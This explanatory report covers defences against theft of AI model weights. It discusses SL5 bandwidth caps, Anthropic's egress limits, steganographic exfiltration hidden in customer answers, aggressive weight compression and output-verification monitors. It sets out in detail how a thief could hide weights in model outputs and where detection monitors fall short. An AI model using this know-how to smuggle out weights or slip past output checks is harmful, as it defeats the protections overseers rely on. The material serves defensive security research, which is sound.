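The SL5 draft standard does not yet specify how low the cap should be, only that it should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. It also leaves open whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether suitable chips will be available in time, and whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

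### Limits that companies already use

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that they restrict the flow of data from the systems that hold weights, and that security systems can block the traffic if they detect unusual bandwidth use. ASL-3 is the company's protection standard, designed to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic hopes eventually to make the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty sending out a model before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's network. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

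According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists ten controls on the weights, including bandwidth limits, two-person approval for access to them, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Without a bandwidth limit, a thief could send out the 3.6-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection between one hourly login and the next.

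Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the public version without showing which six, so outsiders cannot judge how tight the bandwidth limits are.

Less is publicly known about other companies. OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft, but this does not mean either company has a comparable cap.

### Hiding a model in ordinary answers

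A company that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers to customers. Brown and colleagues calculated how long a thief would need to steal the weights through those answers. Their attacker controls the inference servers but can send out only data that looks like ordinary responses. The attacker therefore opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive.

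Hiding data inside something innocent is called steganography. If a sentence would work equally well with "big" or "large", for example, the choice can stand for a 0 or a 1. Published methods can hide up to five bits in an English word, which normally takes up about 40 bits. Brown and colleagues round this to a tenth of the text. The time needed is

days = compressed model size / (output per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

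The calculation assumes that each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, and that the attacker has 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users. If hidden data makes up a tenth of that text, the attacker receives 4.8 billion bits of it a day. At that rate, extracting the full model of 28.8 trillion bits would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With 32-fold compression, it would take about 188 days.

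Brown and colleagues also assume that the company has a 0.1 percent chance each day of detecting the theft. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.25 percent for the full model and 83 percent for the compressed one.

These estimates depend heavily on what customers receive. The other cases add one image, 30 minutes of speech and 30 minutes of video per account each day:

| Output | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
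|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, speech and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A single image a day makes the theft about 50 times as fast, because one image contains as much data as 500 pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The language model could send a short description to an image generator elsewhere, so the servers with the most valuable weights would need to send out only text.

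The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the detection risk is constant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a busier attacker might be easier to catch, but they don't model this. A company might notice 200,000 accounts that behave alike, or responses that don't answer the customers' questions. But the daily risk could also be lower than 0.1 percent, since attackers who used BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for more than a year on average.

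### How much the weights can shrink

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and they need the compressed version to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much further this would let a thief compress the weights.

They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. The compressed file then needs only the list and each group's pattern number. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After unpacking the model, they trained it again.

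The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model that normally stores each weight in 16 bits. They measured its score on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25 percent:

| Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |

At 1.15 bits, a model compressed with an existing method for running models efficiently scored 23.5 percent, no better than guessing. The repair training used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original model's training data. The same training did not help a model with random weights, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the original model's knowledge.

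The 188-day estimate assumes slightly more compression than any of these tests used, and the 28-fold version was already noticeably worse than the original. With 14-fold compression, which did little damage, the text-only theft would take about 430 days and succeed 65 percent of the time.

The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per weight, although Brown and colleagues used only a twentieth as much training to repair it. They still suspect that large models compress better. In Llama-3-70B, the compressed weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits each, which would be 160-fold compression. The text-only theft would then take about 38 days. But Brown and colleagues compared only the weights and did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. A frontier model may also have more than 20 times as many weights as Llama-3-70B.

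A company can train a model so that its weights are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried this on another small model and made the compressed file roughly 3 to 10 percent larger. That would add less than three weeks to a 188-day theft.

Compression could also expose the thief, because it uses computing power and memory on the compromised servers, and the company might notice the extra load. The thief could make this less visible by compressing a small piece at a time, though that might slow down the theft.

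### Combining a cap with rotation

Suppose a company wants the theft of the 3.6-terabyte model to take at least two years. The thief must then receive no more than about 457 kilobits per second, or 14 kilobits per second if the model is compressed 32-fold. To meet the lower limit in the text-only example, where the thief receives 56 kilobits per second, the company would have to limit the thief to about 51,000 accounts instead of 200,000, or cut the hidden share by three quarters.

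Making the theft take two years helps only if the company has a good chance of finding the thief in that time. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent each day, the thief has a 48 percent chance of success. If better monitoring raises the daily chance of detection to 0.5 percent, the thief's chance falls to about 3 percent.

Rotation also becomes more useful when the transfer is slow. The earlier formula for reset interval and return time gives the following results for the 188-day theft, if every reset shuts the thief out completely:

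| Reset interval | Total time with a 2-day return | Entries | Total time with a 4-hour return | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 192 days | 3 | 188 days | 3 |
| 30 days | 201 days | 7 | 189 days | 7 |
| 7 days | 263 days | 38 | 193 days | 28 |
| 3 days | 564 days | 188 | 199 days | 67 |
| 1 day | Never finishes | – | 226 days | 226 |

If the thief can get back in within four hours of each reset, even daily resets add little more than a month to the theft. But the thief has to break in 226 times, whereas a 90-second transfer would take one break-in. With weekly resets and an independent 5 percent risk of detection at each break-in, the thief's chance of success is 14 percent if getting back in takes two days and 24 percent if it takes four hours. If the risk is 1 percent, those chances rise to 68 and 75 percent.

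Resets do not delay a thief who can capture every new credential, but the cap still gives the company 188 days to catch that thief some other way.

Releasing a new model can also work as a form of rotation. If the company deletes the old weights from its servers after four months, a thief who needed six months to copy them out gets only about two thirds of the model. This helps only if the company deletes every copy, including any the thief has saved elsewhere in the company's network.

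### Customers, distant data centres and portable drives

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed an upload limit in February 2024, before the SL5 draft. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, he gave about a 60 percent chance that upload limits and serious work on compressing the model's answers would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

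The most obvious difficulty is that a cap must leave room for the text sent to customers. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, an online post, estimates that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap just large enough for the text would therefore also allow the whole model to be sent out in a day. A reader estimated that a single data centre might send one to ten terabytes a day, but thought that models could be equally large, so the result would be similar.

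Another reader pointed out that a thief who used the whole allowance would leave no room for answers, and people would notice every request failing for 24 hours. The post's author agreed. A careful thief would use only the spare capacity a company keeps for busy periods. If the cap were 5 percent above normal traffic, for example, the thief could send 50 gigabytes a day without disrupting service. A one-terabyte model would take 20 days at that rate, or 15 hours with 32-fold compression.

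The SL5 draft avoids this conflict because the network it describes does not serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do much of its AI research, which makes its best model worth more for internal use than as a product. A company that also wanted to sell that model would have to put a copy outside the SL5 network, where the cap would no longer protect it.

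Companies may train one model in several data centres at once, and those sites must keep exchanging adjustments to the weights. Each full set of adjustments contains as many numbers as the model itself. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make training across distant sites infeasible. They speculate that sites could instead exchange their results by drive once a day during reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. They do not know whether any encrypted long-distance link could withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

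A person can bypass the network by carrying data out on a drive. If copying 3.6 terabytes and walking out of the building takes an hour, the data has moved at eight gigabits per second, almost as fast as over the open connection. Greenblatt's proposal is not meant to stop this. The draft requires two authorised people to be present in secure areas at all times, bans wireless devices there, and requires an escort for anyone without the highest clearance. But its rule for large transfers means that staff would regularly carry encrypted weights between sites, so a thief who recruited a courier and stole the key could avoid the cap.

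### Checking the answers

A company can also reduce the share of each answer that a thief can use. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) suggests having a second language model look for text that seems unlikely to be a normal answer. Even if one gigabyte a day escaped the filter, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 days. The filter could catch long strings of random characters, but a thief can hide data in natural-sounding sentences.

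*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposed a stricter check. A language model usually chooses each token at random from several likely ones, but the choice depends on a starting number called a seed. If the company records the prompt and the seed, a separate computer can rerun the model and should get almost the same answer. If a thief has changed "big" to "large" to carry a hidden bit, the second run will probably produce "big".

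The two runs do not always match, even when nobody has interfered. AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting small rounding differences can change which token the model chooses. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token uncertain in about 2 percent of cases. Their method calculates how likely each token would be in an honest run and flags tokens that are too unlikely. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the small variations that an honest server might also produce.

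The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using answers to 500 real prompts. For the largest, they limited hidden messages to less than 0.5 percent of the data the answers could otherwise carry, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 percent. At that limit, a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the computer can process all of its tokens at once. The company needs to check only a random sample.

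This could greatly slow the theft in the text-only example. Ten pages contain about 6,700 tokens, each of which can carry at most about 17 bits. If only 0.5 percent of that capacity is available, each account receives about 570 hidden bits a day, compared with 24,000 in Brown and colleagues' estimate. Stealing the compressed weights would then take more than 20 years instead of 188 days.

The thief also has to pay for the answers. In *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, an online discussion of the method, one reader estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would take 57 billion tokens and cost $1.4 million at $25 per million tokens. The reader appears to have counted bytes as bits, so the correct figures are about 455 billion tokens and $11 million. If a thief could use only 0.5 percent of the capacity, the cost would rise to about $2.3 billion, more than twice the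 budget of RAND's SL5 attacker. Compressing the weights 14-fold would cut that to about $160 million.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking computer and its records are secure, and that the thief cannot predict which answers the company will check. An intruder with months inside the network could try to break those assumptions. The method also does not cover other ways to get data out, such as signals in the timing of responses. They tested it only on text, so a company whose servers also send images or speech would need another way to check those.

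### Making the answers smaller

If a company compresses its answers before they leave the enclave, it can set a lower cap without turning customers away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to do this. A language model can predict much of a text, so the company needs to send only the information the prediction misses. A computer outside the enclave uses the same model to reconstruct the answer exactly. This reduced chatbot answers to 18 percent of their original size, or 9 percent when the researchers trained small add-ons for topics such as programming.

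Asking the model to rewrite its answer more briefly reduced the size to about 3 percent. The customer then gets a different text, which may leave out useful explanation.

In the most extreme method, a small model outside the enclave drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger, more capable model inside returns one bit for each question, and the small model uses these bits to revise its draft. Only the ten bits leave the enclave, which is between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of the size of a full answer.

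The thief can compress the weights too, however. If the model and the uncompressed daily answers are each one terabyte, and the thief fills the entire cap, the theft takes:

| How answers leave the enclave | Full model | Model compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 day | 45 minutes |
| Exact compression to 9% | 11 days | 8 hours |
| Brief rewriting to 3% | 33 days | 1 day |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 250 to 1,700 days | 8 to 52 days |

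Reducing the answers to 3 percent of their size therefore only offsets what the thief gains by compressing the weights. Rinberg and colleagues expect weights to be harder to compress than text, but Brown and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference may be small or may even favour the thief.

The yes-or-no method would give the company a clear advantage, but it is not ready for general use. On problems that Anthropic's small Haiku model got wrong and a larger model got right, Haiku reached the correct solution with ten answers from the large Opus model in 23 to 72 percent of cases on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19 percent of its mistakes by answering its own questions and 23 percent with Opus's help. The method cannot supply a fact unless Haiku can generate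 a question about it, and the researchers did not test it on open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing.
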